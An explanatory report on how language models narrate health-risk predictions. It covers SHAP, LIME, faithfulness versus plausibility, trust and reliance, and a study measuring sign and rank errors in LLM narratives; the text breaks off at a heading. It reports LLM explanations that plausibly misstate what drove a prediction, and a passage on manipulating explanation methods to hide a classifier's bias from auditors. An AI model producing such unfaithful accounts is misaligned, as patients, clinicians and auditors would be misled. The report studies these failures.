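# Language-model explanations of health risk predictions: what they reveal and how they affect trust

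## The predictions, the explanations and the people who read them

Many health apps and clinical tools now use a trained statistical model to estimate a person's chance of having or developing a disease, and a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to explain the estimate in ordinary language. In a typical exchange, a user enters their age, weight and some recent test results and asks about diabetes. The chatbot replies that the risk is 26% and adds a few sentences naming blood glucose and age among the factors that mattered most. The user then has to decide whether to book a blood test.

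*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults from June 2026. It found that 34% ever use chatbots for health, with 20% using them to understand lab results and 22% to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis. The published questions do not separate chatbots backed by a dedicated disease model from those without one, so the share of adults who have read an explanation like the one in the 26% example is unknown, and presumably much smaller than 34%.

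### From a person's data to a label

The 26% comes from a classifier, a model that takes a person's data or an image and returns a category or a probability. Developers train it on records of past patients with known outcomes, adjusting it until its outputs fit those outcomes. Each input, such as blood glucose or age, is called a feature.

To turn a probability into advice, somebody has to choose a threshold, the cut-off above which the tool reports "high risk" or "diabetes". The user in the example would get a reassuring label with a threshold of 50% but a warning with a threshold of 15%, even though the person and the model are the same.

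*An Interpretable Center-Specific Machine Learning Model for Risk Stratification*, a pilot study of complications after heart-valve surgery, illustrates the trade-off in choosing a cut-off. At a cut-off of 15%, its model flagged 63.0% of the patients who had complications (the sensitivity) and cleared 75.5% of those who did not (the specificity). Together with the study's other figures, these rates imply that about 14 in every 100 patients had complications. The model flagged about 9 of those 14, along with 21 patients who had none. A lower cut-off would catch some of the five it missed but raise more false alarms. Which cut-off is better depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a needless follow-up, which cannot be determined from the data.

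A classifier's probabilities are well calibrated if they match how often the outcome occurs. Of all the people who receive a figure of 26%, about 26 in 100 should turn out to have the disease. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* separates calibration from discrimination, which is the ability to rank sicker patients above healthier ones. If a developer halved every probability from a well-calibrated classifier, the ranking would stay the same, but the probabilities patients read would be too low.

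Ordinary training choices can also disturb calibration. *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues, 2026) describes a diabetes tool for clinicians built from a dataset in which 65% of the records showed no diabetes. The researchers balanced the two groups by randomly repeating records of diabetic patients. This helps a classifier find cases, but it tends to push predicted probabilities above the true rates unless someone corrects them afterwards.

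Nobody can check a predicted diabetes risk of 26% against one person, because that person either has diabetes or does not. So when researchers study whether people follow right advice and reject wrong advice, they usually judge the advice by its predicted label (diabetes or no diabetes).

### Three ways to produce the same paragraph

The sentences that follow the 26% look much the same however the software produced them, but what they can reveal depends on what the language model was given.

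In some systems, software first computes feature contributions, which measure how far each feature moved a prediction from the model's average output. SHAP values are the most common kind, and a method called LIME produces a similar but rougher kind. A language model then turns the numbers into prose, called a narrative. *A Mobile Application Front-End for Presenting Explainable AI Results* (Willson, Radityo and colleagues, 2026) describes an Android prototype for Indonesian users that works this way. A server computes the diabetes risk and the SHAP values, and OpenAI's GPT-4o writes two or three sentences about each risk factor. A narrative can reveal what moved the classifier's output for a particular person, provided that the method computed the contributions well and the prose reports them correctly. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), the two small language models reported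 the direction of a feature's effect correctly only 71–76% of the time.

A language model can also write an explanation without access, meaning that it receives the patient's data and the classifier's answer but no computation of what drove that answer. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) includes a roughly similar system outside medicine, in which a text generator writes a short justification from the case and the classifier's probabilities. Such an explanation can reveal what a well-read writer would expect to drive such a prediction. Any match with what actually drove it is a coincidence, though perhaps a frequent one where the classifier has learned textbook medicine.

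Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, describes the same set-up as a predictor followed by a narrator. Wang writes about language models that account for human choices, but the argument also applies to classifiers. Neither an accurate prediction nor a persuasive account is evidence that the narrator has identified the source of the prediction. Wang suggests withholding or swapping the outcome to see whether the account stays aligned with it. For the diabetes chatbot, swapping the outcome would mean giving the language model the opposite label. If it then wrote an equally convincing case for low risk from the same data, the original text would deserve little credit as an explanation.

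In the remaining case, there is no separate classifier, and the language model makes the prediction itself and gives its own reasons, which this report calls a self-explanation. *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (2026) gives a simple example, a prompt that tells the language model to act as a medical risk expert and asks for a short explanation, then a number between 0 and 1 for the chance of heart disease. A self-explanation could reveal the model's actual reasons if the model can report them and does, but there is some evidence that it often can't. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), a study of financial data, found that the effect a language model stated for a feature was sometimes the opposite of the one SHAP measured. Asking for a rationale raised agreement only modestly, from 50.0% to 57.2% for Google's Gemma-2-9B, a small model from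 2024. Newer models may do better.

Consumers already encounter this arrangement, or something close to it. A column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes how its writer gave ChatGPT Health a decade of Apple Watch data, including 29 million steps, and asked it to grade his cardiac health. It gave him an F, but his doctor disagreed and put him at very low risk of a heart attack. According to MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* (2026), the grade also changed each time he uploaded the same information. Reasons drawn only from his data could not explain those changes, because the data had stayed the same.

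One tool can also combine these arrangements. Mannocci and colleagues built a system with a conventional classifier (a random forest, which combines many decision trees) and a language model that looks up medical reference texts and makes its own diagnosis from the patient's data. When the two diagnoses match, the tool shows the clinician the classifier's prediction alongside the language model's reasons, which are reasons for its own diagnosis and not an account of how the classifier reached the same one.

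Keeping only the explanations for cases where the random forest and the language model agree lowers the error rate only slightly. The random forest was right in 75% of test cases and the language model in 71%, and they agreed in 82%. They were therefore both right in about 64% of cases and both wrong in about 18%. So about 22% of the remaining explanations support a wrong prediction, compared with the random forest's error rate of 25% without the filter.

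### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the prediction, and plausible if it sounds right to the reader. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that fluent, persuasive text can fail to capture the computations behind an output. Readers can judge plausibility from the text alone, but judging faithfulness requires testing the model, and the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results.

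One patient in the work of Mannocci and colleagues shows how a language model's explanation can seem plausible to a reader even when it is incomplete. The patient was 36, with a body mass index of 36.4 and a glucose reading of 187. Both models correctly answered "diabetes". The language model's text cited reference documents, gave 70 to 99 mg/dL as the normal range for blood glucose, and based its conclusion on the glucose reading alone. Mannocci and colleagues consider this consistent with LIME, which also ranked glucose first, with a weight of 0.319. But LIME also gave some weight to body mass index (0.114) and age (0.067), which the text lists as relevant but does not use.

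The explanation's medical content is less reliable than its agreement with LIME. The language model compared a glucose value of 187 with ranges for a fasting patient, but this dataset records glucose two hours after a sugary drink. On that test, 187 falls in the prediabetic range of 140 to 199. The explanation's central comparison is therefore wrong, although the text is fluent, has references and supports a correct answer.

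Faithful explanations can also sound wrong, and they are most useful when they do. Suppose a classifier relies heavily on a quirk of one hospital's record-keeping. A faithful explanation would name the quirk, and an alert doctor would discount the prediction, whereas a merely plausible explanation would cite glucose levels instead. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warns that doctors who accept unfaithful explanations without checking them may give the wrong treatment and harm patients. It argues that language models' explanations tend towards plausibility because of how developers train the models.

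### Trust and reliance

Trust is what a person believes or reports about how dependable a system is, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is how the person acts on the system's output. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures of reliance. The switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer and adopt the AI's. The weight of advice is how far people move from their first answer towards the AI's. For example, if someone first guesses a risk of 10%, sees the chatbot's estimate of 26% and settles on 18%, the weight is 0.5 because they moved half the distance.

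Neither measure shows whether moving was a good idea. For that, researchers also need to know whether the advice was right, which gives four outcomes:

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. To measure this ability, an experiment has to include some wrong advice, because if the AI is always right, participants who follow it blindly get a perfect score.

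A reader's trust score can rise even if the reader loses this ability altogether. Suppose a classifier gives the right yes-or-no answer in 75 cases out of 100, and a reader follows it 80% of the time without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The reader follows 60 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and rejects 15 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so 65 of the final decisions are correct. If explanations then persuade the reader to follow every answer, trust rises and correct decisions increase from 65 to 75, but the reader catches none of the classifier's 25 errors, down from 5. The explanations have only increased deference, the tendency to follow the AI whether or not it is right. In a group of patients for whom the classifier is wrong more often than right, the same increase in deference would lower the number of correct decisions.

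*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested whether people over-rely when their trust is high and under-rely when it is low. It cites earlier work which found that a general disposition to trust did not predict reliance. Public surveys are less suited to studying how trust relates to reliance, because they rarely establish who got good advice. Gallup found that 33% of people who had recently used AI for health information trusted it, and that 14% had skipped a visit to a doctor or other provider because of it. Some of those visits were presumably unnecessary, so skipping them was appropriate reliance, but others may have been needed, and the survey results can't show which were which.

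### The patient and the clinician

A patient alone with a phone usually has no second opinion available and lacks the training to form one. This group is growing. KFF (2026), a health policy organisation, found in a May 2026 poll of 2,480 US adults that 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. Of all adults, 56% felt confident that they could tell true from false in what a chatbot told them about health, including 69% of monthly users and 51% of those who used AI for this occasionally or never. The poll did not test whether confident respondents were any better at telling true from false.

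Such a reader first needs to know whether 26% is the chance of having diabetes now or of developing it within a given number of years, and whether it is high for someone of their age. They also need to know what to do next and what would make the estimate unreliable.

Willson and colleagues surveyed 183 potential users before building their app. Of these, 85.2% considered narrative text essential, and simple pie and bar charts scored better for comprehension than the standard technical plots. When 12 people tried the finished prototype, those with less schooling struggled with the charts and relied on the text. The average score for understanding was 4.31 out of 5, but participants rated themselves, and the reported ratings do not cover whether anyone could spot a wrong prediction.

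The app also shows percentages that are easy to confuse. One card lists body mass index as accounting for 17.0% of the total influence on the result. This is its share of the classifier's feature contributions, but a patient who has just seen a risk percentage could take it for 17 percentage points of risk, or for the amount of risk that losing weight would remove.

A clinician starts from a better position because they have the patient's record, can examine the patient and order a confirmatory test, and have often formed a view before reading the tool's output. They need an explanation they can check against what they already know, not a lesson on what diabetes is. If an explanation faithfully names glucose as the main driver, a doctor who knows that the patient is taking steroids, which raise blood glucose, has a specific reason to doubt the prediction. A doctor who knows how the laboratory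 took the sample could have caught the fasting-range mistake in the example above. Such checks work only if the explanation reports what the classifier used and the doctor has time to look.

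## How an explanation method assigns credit to a patient's data

A trained classifier computes a patient's 26% risk from all the features at once, often through hundreds of decision trees or thousands of numerical weights, and how much one feature matters can depend on the others. The classifier doesn't list its reasons, so the common explanation methods feed it altered versions of the patient's data, record how the output changes and condense the changes into a few numbers. Researchers call these methods post hoc because they are applied after training.

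### The Shapley calculation

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP values, which apply a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payout among players. The players are the features, and the payout is the difference between a patient's prediction and the model's average output.

Take an invented classifier with three features: glucose, body mass index (BMI) and physical activity. Its average output is 10%. To find the output "with only glucose known", the software takes the records of many other people, puts this patient's glucose into each one, runs the classifier on all of them and averages the results. Suppose that gives 20%. Doing the same for every combination of features gives eight figures:

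| Known so far | Activity unknown | Activity known |
|---|---|---|
| Neither glucose nor BMI | 10% | 6% |
| Glucose | 20% | 16% |
| BMI | 14% | 10% |
| Glucose and BMI | 30% | 26% |

The credit that glucose deserves depends on when it enters. If it comes first, it moves the estimate from 10% to 20%, or 10 points. If it comes after BMI, it moves the estimate from 14% to 30%, or 16 points. There is no good reason to prefer one order, so the Shapley rule averages over all of them. Three features can enter in six orders:

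| Order of entry | Glucose | BMI | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose, BMI, activity | +10 | +10 | −4 |
| Glucose, activity, BMI | +10 | +10 | −4 |
| BMI, glucose, activity | +16 | +4 | −4 |
| BMI, activity, glucose | +16 | +4 | −4 |
| Activity, glucose, BMI | +10 | +10 | −4 |
| Activity, BMI, glucose | +16 | +4 | −4 |
| **Average** | **+13** | **+7** | **−4** |

Every row adds up to 16 points, so the averages do too, and 10 + 13 + 7 − 4 = 26.

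The general formula gives the same result without listing the orders. Write $F$ for the set of all features, $S$ for a set of features already known, and $v(S)$ for the average output when only those are known. The contribution of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in the prediction when feature $i$ is added to the set $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. For glucose, $S$ can be empty (weight 1/3, change 10), BMI alone (1/6, 16), activity alone (1/6, 10), or both (1/3, 16). The weighted sum is 3.33 + 2.67 + 1.67 + 5.33 = 13. For BMI, the changes are 4 when $S$ is empty, 10 for glucose alone, 4 for activity alone, and 10 for both, and the same weights give 7.

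In the example, glucose alone adds 10 points and BMI alone adds 4, which would take the estimate to 24%, but the two together take it to 30%. The Shapley rule splits the extra 6 points from the combination equally between the two features. Lundberg and Lee prove that only this rule satisfies three conditions. The contributions must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must get nothing, and a feature's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature matters at least as much in every context. The proof shows how to divide the credit once the eight figures are fixed, but not how to compute them, which causes much of the trouble described below.

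The number of averages doubles with each added feature, from eight for three features to more than a million for twenty. Software therefore estimates the contributions from a sample of combinations, or uses faster methods for particular kinds of model, such as decision trees.

The size of a contribution also depends on its unit. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, a primer for clinical researchers, note that the same plot can show contributions as probabilities or as log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of disease and the chance of no disease). In log-odds, the invented patient's contributions are +1.00 for glucose, +0.51 for BMI and −0.36 for activity. A reader who took +0.51 to mean half a percentage point would understate the role of BMI more than tenfold.

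### LIME and counterfactuals

LIME, described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), approximates the classifier with a simpler model that only has to match it on records similar to one patient's. The software makes many altered copies of the patient's record and gets the classifier's output for each. It then fits a linear formula, limited to a handful of features, to those outputs, giving the most weight to the copies that most resemble the original record. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. In the paper's example, the explanation for a prediction of flu lists sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

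LIME's coefficients depend on how close a copy must be to the patient to count, which someone has to choose. If a classifier's risk climbs steeply above a glucose of 140 and the patient is at 130, glucose gets a small coefficient when only close copies count and a large one when more distant copies count too. The coefficients also don't necessarily add up to the gap between the prediction and the average, so a reader can't treat them as a breakdown of the 26%.

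A counterfactual describes how a patient's data would have to differ for the classifier to give another answer. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) searches for an altered record that reaches the target output while staying as close as possible to the real one. It measures closeness by dividing each change by how much that feature normally varies between people and adding up the results, which tends to leave most features unchanged. The paper applies this method to a neural network that scored diabetes risk from eight features for women of Pima heritage. One woman would have scored 0.51 if her two-hour insulin level had been 154.3. Another would have needed both a glucose level of 158.3 and an insulin level of 160.5 to reach the same score.

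A counterfactual is easier to follow than a list of contributions and closer to what a patient wants to know. But one patient usually has many counterfactuals, and a tool that shows only one hides the rest. The search also treats each feature as if it could change alone, though nobody can change their insulin level without affecting anything else. The paper defends this simplification partly because counterfactuals can help people check their own data for errors, which doesn't require a theory of how the body works.

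### What the numbers leave out

The "+7 from BMI" describes how the classifier uses BMI, not how much this patient would benefit from losing weight. In the invented model, adding BMI when the patient's glucose and activity are already known raises the predicted risk by 10 points, from 16% to 26%. The figure of 7 is lower because it also averages in orders where BMI is added before glucose or activity is known. The comparison is also with other people's BMIs, not with a weight this patient might reach. In a real patient, other measurements would change too. Losing weight often lowers glucose, so the true benefit could be larger than the model suggests, or smaller if BMI partly stands in for something else, such as diet or income.

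Padmanabhan and colleagues describe a 2015 case in which a risk model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to have complications. These patients did better because doctors treated them more aggressively. A faithful explanation of the model would list asthma as lowering the risk, which would help a doctor check the model, but a patient could take it as reassurance. Attieh, Al Hazzouri and colleagues (2026), in *Cardiotoxicity of Anthracyclines and HER2‐Targeted Therapies*, similarly note that in models of heart damage from cancer drugs, a high SHAP value shows that a feature influenced the model but doesn't identify a biological mechanism.

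A feature's SHAP value depends on the population the patient is compared with. For a simple linear model, it is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and that population's average. In a model that weights glucose at 0.2 points per mg/dL, a patient's glucose of 150 contributes +8 points against a general population averaging 110, but −4 points against the patients of a diabetes clinic averaging 170.

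For one patient in the heart-disease data used by Padmanabhan and colleagues, the contributions sum to −0.19, which the primer describes as a risk about 36% below average. Those two figures imply an average risk of roughly 53% in the dataset and a risk of about 34% for this patient. Telling the patient that most of their results "lowered the risk" could be accurate and still mislead someone with a one-in-three chance of heart disease into feeling safe.

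Small choices in data preparation can also change an explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) kept a classifier fixed and grouped age, a continuous feature, into bands. The predicted class changed in only 0.8–5.8% of cases, but in 45–94% of cases the SHAP values changed substantially while the class stayed the same.

**Correlated features.** Suppose a hospital measures blood sugar with two nearly identical tests, and the classifier uses both equally. The 13 points for glucose would then be split into about 6.5 for each test, making BMI, at 7, the largest factor. A chatbot that mentions only the largest factor would mention BMI, although the classifier relies on blood sugar as much as before.

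Researchers also disagree, more fundamentally, about what "unknown" should mean. Suppose a classifier uses BMI and ignores waist size. If the software fills in unknown features from randomly chosen people, waist size gets no credit, because changing it never changes the output. If the software uses people who resemble the patient in the known features, waist size gets some credit, because a large waist makes a high BMI likely. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the two approaches agree in general only when the features are independent of one another, which health measurements almost never are. Random filling seems the better choice for someone checking what the classifier computes. However, it creates people who could not exist, such as someone with a BMI of 40 and a 60-centimetre waist, and the classifier's outputs for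 them mean little.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) found that leading methods often gave different explanations, and 84% of the practitioners interviewed had encountered this at work. On credit data, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but ordered them differently, and the feature LIME ranked first was eleventh under SHAP. This order determines which factors appear in a written explanation that has room for only two or three.

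Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which method is correct is usually the wrong question, since each is correct for its own assumptions. That is fair when methods define credit differently, but some of the disagreement comes from estimation error. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* repeated each calculation on the same case and found that LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP.

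In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) applied SHAP and LIME to a model whose most important features could be read directly, which allowed an unusually good check of both methods. They scored how closely each method's ranking of the features matched the model's own, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. SHAP reached 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500. LIME stayed near 0.63 regardless of sample count, and its overlap score implies that it found about six of the ten strongest features. These rankings were for the whole population, so they don't give an error rate for one patient's explanation. Part of the mismatch may also come from different definitions of importance.

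**Manipulation.** Explanations can also be made misleading on purpose. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) used criminal justice and lending data to show that a classifier deciding purely by race could be made to look harmless under both methods. In *The Unseen Hand*, Khan and Khan (2026) report a different manipulation, which cut the SHAP value for gender to almost zero on the records of 520 people in a Bangladeshi diabetes dataset. This manipulation changes which person receives which score, so an auditor who could compare the scores with the classifier's original outputs should be able to notice it. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) reruns the 2019 set-up against a newer explanation method, which it presents as invulnerable to this kind of masking. Deliberate deception is probably a smaller worry for a patient with a health app than an ill-chosen comparison population.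 Deception matters more to a regulator or hospital that relies on the vendor's explanations to check for bias.

### The case for models that people can read directly

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, concludes that developers should stop trying to fix explanations and use models simple enough not to need them. She argues mainly that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful, because one that reproduced everything the model computes could replace the model. An explanation method that is right 90% of the time is wrong for one patient in ten, and no one can tell which patients those are.

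This argument applies more strongly to LIME than to SHAP, because LIME explains the classifier through a second model that approximates it, and the approximation can be wrong. An exactly computed SHAP value is the correct answer to a narrow question about averages, but readers may mistake it for the answer to a broader one. Rudin's proposed term for such outputs, "summaries of predictions", would suit SHAP values well.

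Readable models can be more flexible than a short checklist. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* describes generalized additive models, which give each feature its own risk curve and add the results, much as hospital severity scores add points. A doctor can find a patient's glucose on the curve and see what it contributes. A popular version, the explainable boosting machine, builds its curves from many small decision trees and can include some pairs of features that act together. *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026) notes that the various methods of assigning credit give the same result for purely additive models. These models have no combined effect, like the 6 points in the worked example, to divide between features.

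Even with a readable model, the BMI curve shows an association rather than the effect of losing weight, two overlapping blood tests share credit, and a language model can misstate the curve when describing it.

The main reply to Rudin is that complex models sometimes predict better, and a patient may prefer a more accurate prediction with an imperfect explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues add that an explanation method that works on any model lets developers compare models and catch bad ones. In one of their tests, a classifier sorted online posts about atheism and Christianity with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words unrelated to either subject, such as "Posting" and "Host". Rudin answers that for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of test results, the trade-off between accuracy and readability is largely a myth. She also argues that a readable model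 helps developers find errors in the data, which can make the final model more accurate.

Most comparisons use the AUC, which is the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen person with the disease than for a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

The largest recent health comparison supports Rudin. Bin Tareaf and colleagues trained ten kinds of model to identify past heart attacks among 442,067 respondents to a US health survey. An explainable boosting machine reached an AUC of 0.8430, against 0.8440 for the best complex model. In 1,000 pairs of people, one with a past heart attack and one without, the complex model would rank about one more pair correctly. Even logistic regression reached 0.8405. The choice of features mattered far more than the choice of model. Removing two features lowered every model's AUC by about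 0.05. These were a previous diagnosis of angina or coronary disease and a record of a chest scan, both signs that a doctor had already suspected heart trouble. The models identified self-reported past heart attacks, so the result may not apply to predicting future ones.

*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) found much the same across 40 datasets, 16 of them artificially generated. The explainable boosting machine averaged 0.9188, and two leading tree-based models averaged 0.9174 and 0.9168. The paper's own models, which are more compact and easier to take in at a glance, averaged 0.9105 and 0.9048. Making a model readable as a set of curves may therefore reduce accuracy very little, while making it simple enough for a patient to follow may reduce it somewhat more.

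Other results favour complex models. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports 0.917 for its most accurate model and 0.900 for an additive one, a difference of 17 correctly ranked pairs per 1,000. Predictors built from the explanations themselves lost little accuracy, which the paper presents as support for pairing a complex model with post-hoc explanations. This is reasonable evidence that the explanations are reliable on average, but not that any particular patient's explanation is right. In a breast cancer study that Attieh and colleagues review, a neural network scored 0.66 for predicting heart damage and logistic regression scored 0.60. They call the difference modest and say it doesn't establish clinical superiority.

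*Integrated Artificial Intelligence Framework for Tuberculosis Treatment Abandonment Prediction* reports larger losses in F1 score, which combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. Logistic regression scored 0.723, reported as 6.4% below the best model, and a decision tree scored 0.716, reported as 12.3% below. The two percentages can't refer to the same best score, so the true gap is unclear. Both models are readable but less flexible than an explainable boosting machine.

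For tables of health data, the accuracy gap is often close to zero when developers use a modern readable model, but it isn't reliably zero. A complex model is therefore hard to justify if nobody has compared it with a readable one. *From Klebsiella and Candida to artificial intelligence*, written by infectious-disease specialists, adopts a similar rule, preferring the readable model when accuracy is equal. Images are harder because a photograph of a mole has no ready-made features like glucose. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains there, but thinks developers can build in some readability without losing accuracy.

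Where a real gap in accuracy remains, the choice of model depends on whether the extra correct predictions outnumber the errors a doctor would catch by reading the simpler model. The comparisons above measure only the models' accuracy, so they can't settle this.

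## How a language model turns feature contributions into prose

Whichever classifier a developer chooses, its feature contributions are numbers, such as +13 for glucose, +7 for BMI and −4 for physical activity. Few patients know how to read these, and some clinicians don't either. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a qualitative study of cardiovascular professionals, one clinician said they did not know what a SHAP value is. Most participants found the study's charts intuitive after a brief explanation, so clinicians may need only a little training. Patients using an app alone don't get that training, which is the main reason to put the numbers into words.

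Earlier software turned feature contributions into prose by using stock sentences that restated each score. SHAPstories, from David Martens and colleagues, instead had a language model write a connected account of why the features led to the prediction. Lay people and experts found these accounts easier to understand than the raw values and preferred them. Explingo, another early system, used one language model to write the explanations and a second to grade them.

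### From the prediction to the paragraph

The classifier produces a probability, and ordinary software computes the contributions. The software then sorts them by size, ignoring the plus or minus sign, so a strong protective factor can rank above a weak harmful one. It keeps the top few, usually three or four, and inserts them into a prewritten prompt. The language model receives only this prompt and writes the text from it.

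*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* publishes a full prompt template. Here is how it would look for the invented patient with a 26% risk, using made-up measurements and a cut-off of 15%:

| Part of the prompt | Content for the diabetes example |
|---|---|
| Data description | What the dataset records and what the classifier predicts |
| Meaning of SHAP values | A larger number means a stronger influence; plus pushes towards diabetes, minus away from it |
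| Patient's values | Fasting glucose 118 mg/dL (average 99), BMI 31 (average 27), activity 100 minutes a week (average 60); predicted risk 26%, cut-off 15% |
| Top features | Glucose +13, BMI +7, activity −4 |
| Task and style | Explain the risk, the order and direction of the main factors, and what to do next, in at most 250 words, without SHAP numbers, bullet points or technical details |

The published template includes averages because a glucose level of 118 means little to most people on its own. But it compares each person only with people who received the favourable outcome, while SHAP contributions are measured from the model's average output. Suppose people with a low predicted risk average 140 minutes of activity a week. The patient's 100 minutes would then look like a shortfall, and a language model might wrongly write that activity raised the risk estimate when it actually lowered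 it. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) uses averages over the whole dataset, which makes this mistake less likely.

Other systems put more into the prompt. The heart-rhythm monitor in *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* includes the prediction model's average output, so the language model can state where the estimate started. In *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) add statistics about the whole patient group and the cut-offs between low and high risk. Their language model can then write that a patient's four visits in two months are well above the average of 1.03.

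A faithful narrative for the invented patient might read:

> Your estimated risk of diabetes is 26%. Your glucose level of 118 mg/dL, above the average of 99, had the largest effect and raised the estimate. Your BMI of 31, above the average of 27, raised it by less. Your 100 minutes of physical activity a week, above the average of 60, lowered it slightly. Because the estimate is above the tool's 15% cut-off, a blood test would be a sensible next step.

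A narrative with a sign error could be identical except for the part about activity:

> Your physical activity also added to your risk. You get 100 minutes a week, less than the recommended 150, and being more active would help lower your risk.

The second version reverses what the classifier computed and gives the patient a false reason for the result. Nothing in it would make a patient suspicious, because it is reasonable health advice.

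The advice to be more active also goes beyond the contributions, which don't show what a change would achieve. The published template encourages such claims because it includes a question about what the person should do next. One sample narrative advises a loan applicant who had asked for a 48-month term to request one closer to 18 months. It scored 100% for faithfulness because the scoring doesn't cover advice. A health app that used the same scoring could give a perfect score to a narrative containing an unsupported promise about losing weight.

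### Scoring the prose against the numbers

To score a narrative, researchers compare what it states about each top feature with the figures in the prompt. Value accuracy is the share of stated feature values that are correct. Sign accuracy is the share of features with the right direction, towards or away from the bad outcome. Rank accuracy is the share of features in the right place in the order of importance. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* uses one formula for all three:

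$$XA = \frac{\sum_{x_j \neq \varnothing} \delta(x_j, x_j^*)}{n - \sum_{x_j = \varnothing} 1}$$

$n$ is the number of features scored, $x_j$ is the claim about feature $j$ in the narrative, and $x_j^*$ is the correct answer. $\delta$ is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. $\varnothing$ means the narrative contains no such claim, so the feature is left out of the calculation.

The narrative with the activity error has all three values and ranks correct but only two of the three signs, so its sign accuracy is 67%. If the narrative had described the patient's BMI as "high" without giving the figure, its value accuracy would still be 100%, because only the two stated values would count. Swapping the order of glucose and BMI would reduce its rank accuracy to 33%, because both features would be in the wrong place.

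He and Martens use the same three measures but count an unstated value as correct. A narrative that gives two values, one wrong, and leaves out the third scores 50% under the formula above and 67% under theirs. Results from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

Checking thousands of narratives by hand would take too long, so the fairness researchers had a second language model, xAI's Grok 4.20, fill in a form for each one. On the form, the model listed in order the three features that the narrative presented as most important, with the direction and value stated for each. It did not receive the correct answers, so it could not copy them. Ordinary code then compared the completed form with the prompt. The researchers chose a model from a company whose models had written none of the narratives, because language models tend to favour text from their own family.

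They also checked 100 forms by hand and found 94 completely correct. Each form has many entries, so the error rate per entry was well below 6%, which is small compared with the differences between the language models that wrote the narratives.

### How five language models performed

The study's four datasets cover loan applications in 1970s Germany, staff turnover at Saudi companies, results at two Portuguese schools, and American law students' bar exams. None concerns health. For each dataset, the researchers trained a random forest, selected 100 people with an unfavourable prediction and computed their SHAP values. Five language models then explained the outcome to each of the 400 people.

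| Language model | Value accuracy | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| mistral-large-2512 | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| ministral-14b | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

With three features per narrative, a sign accuracy of 71.2% means almost one reversed direction per narrative on average, while 98.6% means about one in every 24 narratives. The two most expensive models were the most faithful. The version of gpt-4o-mini dates from July 2024, and newer small models may do better. Small models still matter in health care because a hospital can run them on its own computers without sending patient data to another company.

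All five models copied values fairly well, but the weaker ones had more trouble with signs. In 86% of sign errors, the narrative presented a favourable feature as a reason for the bad outcome, as in the activity example. The small models did this with 51–59% of favourable features, compared with 3% for claude-sonnet-4-6.

Overall sign accuracy makes the small models look better than they are. Many of the top features behind an unfavourable prediction are unfavourable, so a model that called every feature harmful would often be right. For features that helped the person, such as the invented patient's activity, the small models got the direction right only about half the time.

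Everyone in the sample had an unfavourable prediction, so the study can't show how often language models make the opposite error of presenting a harmful factor as reassuring to someone with a low-risk label. In health care, that error could be the more dangerous of the two.

### Why the errors happen

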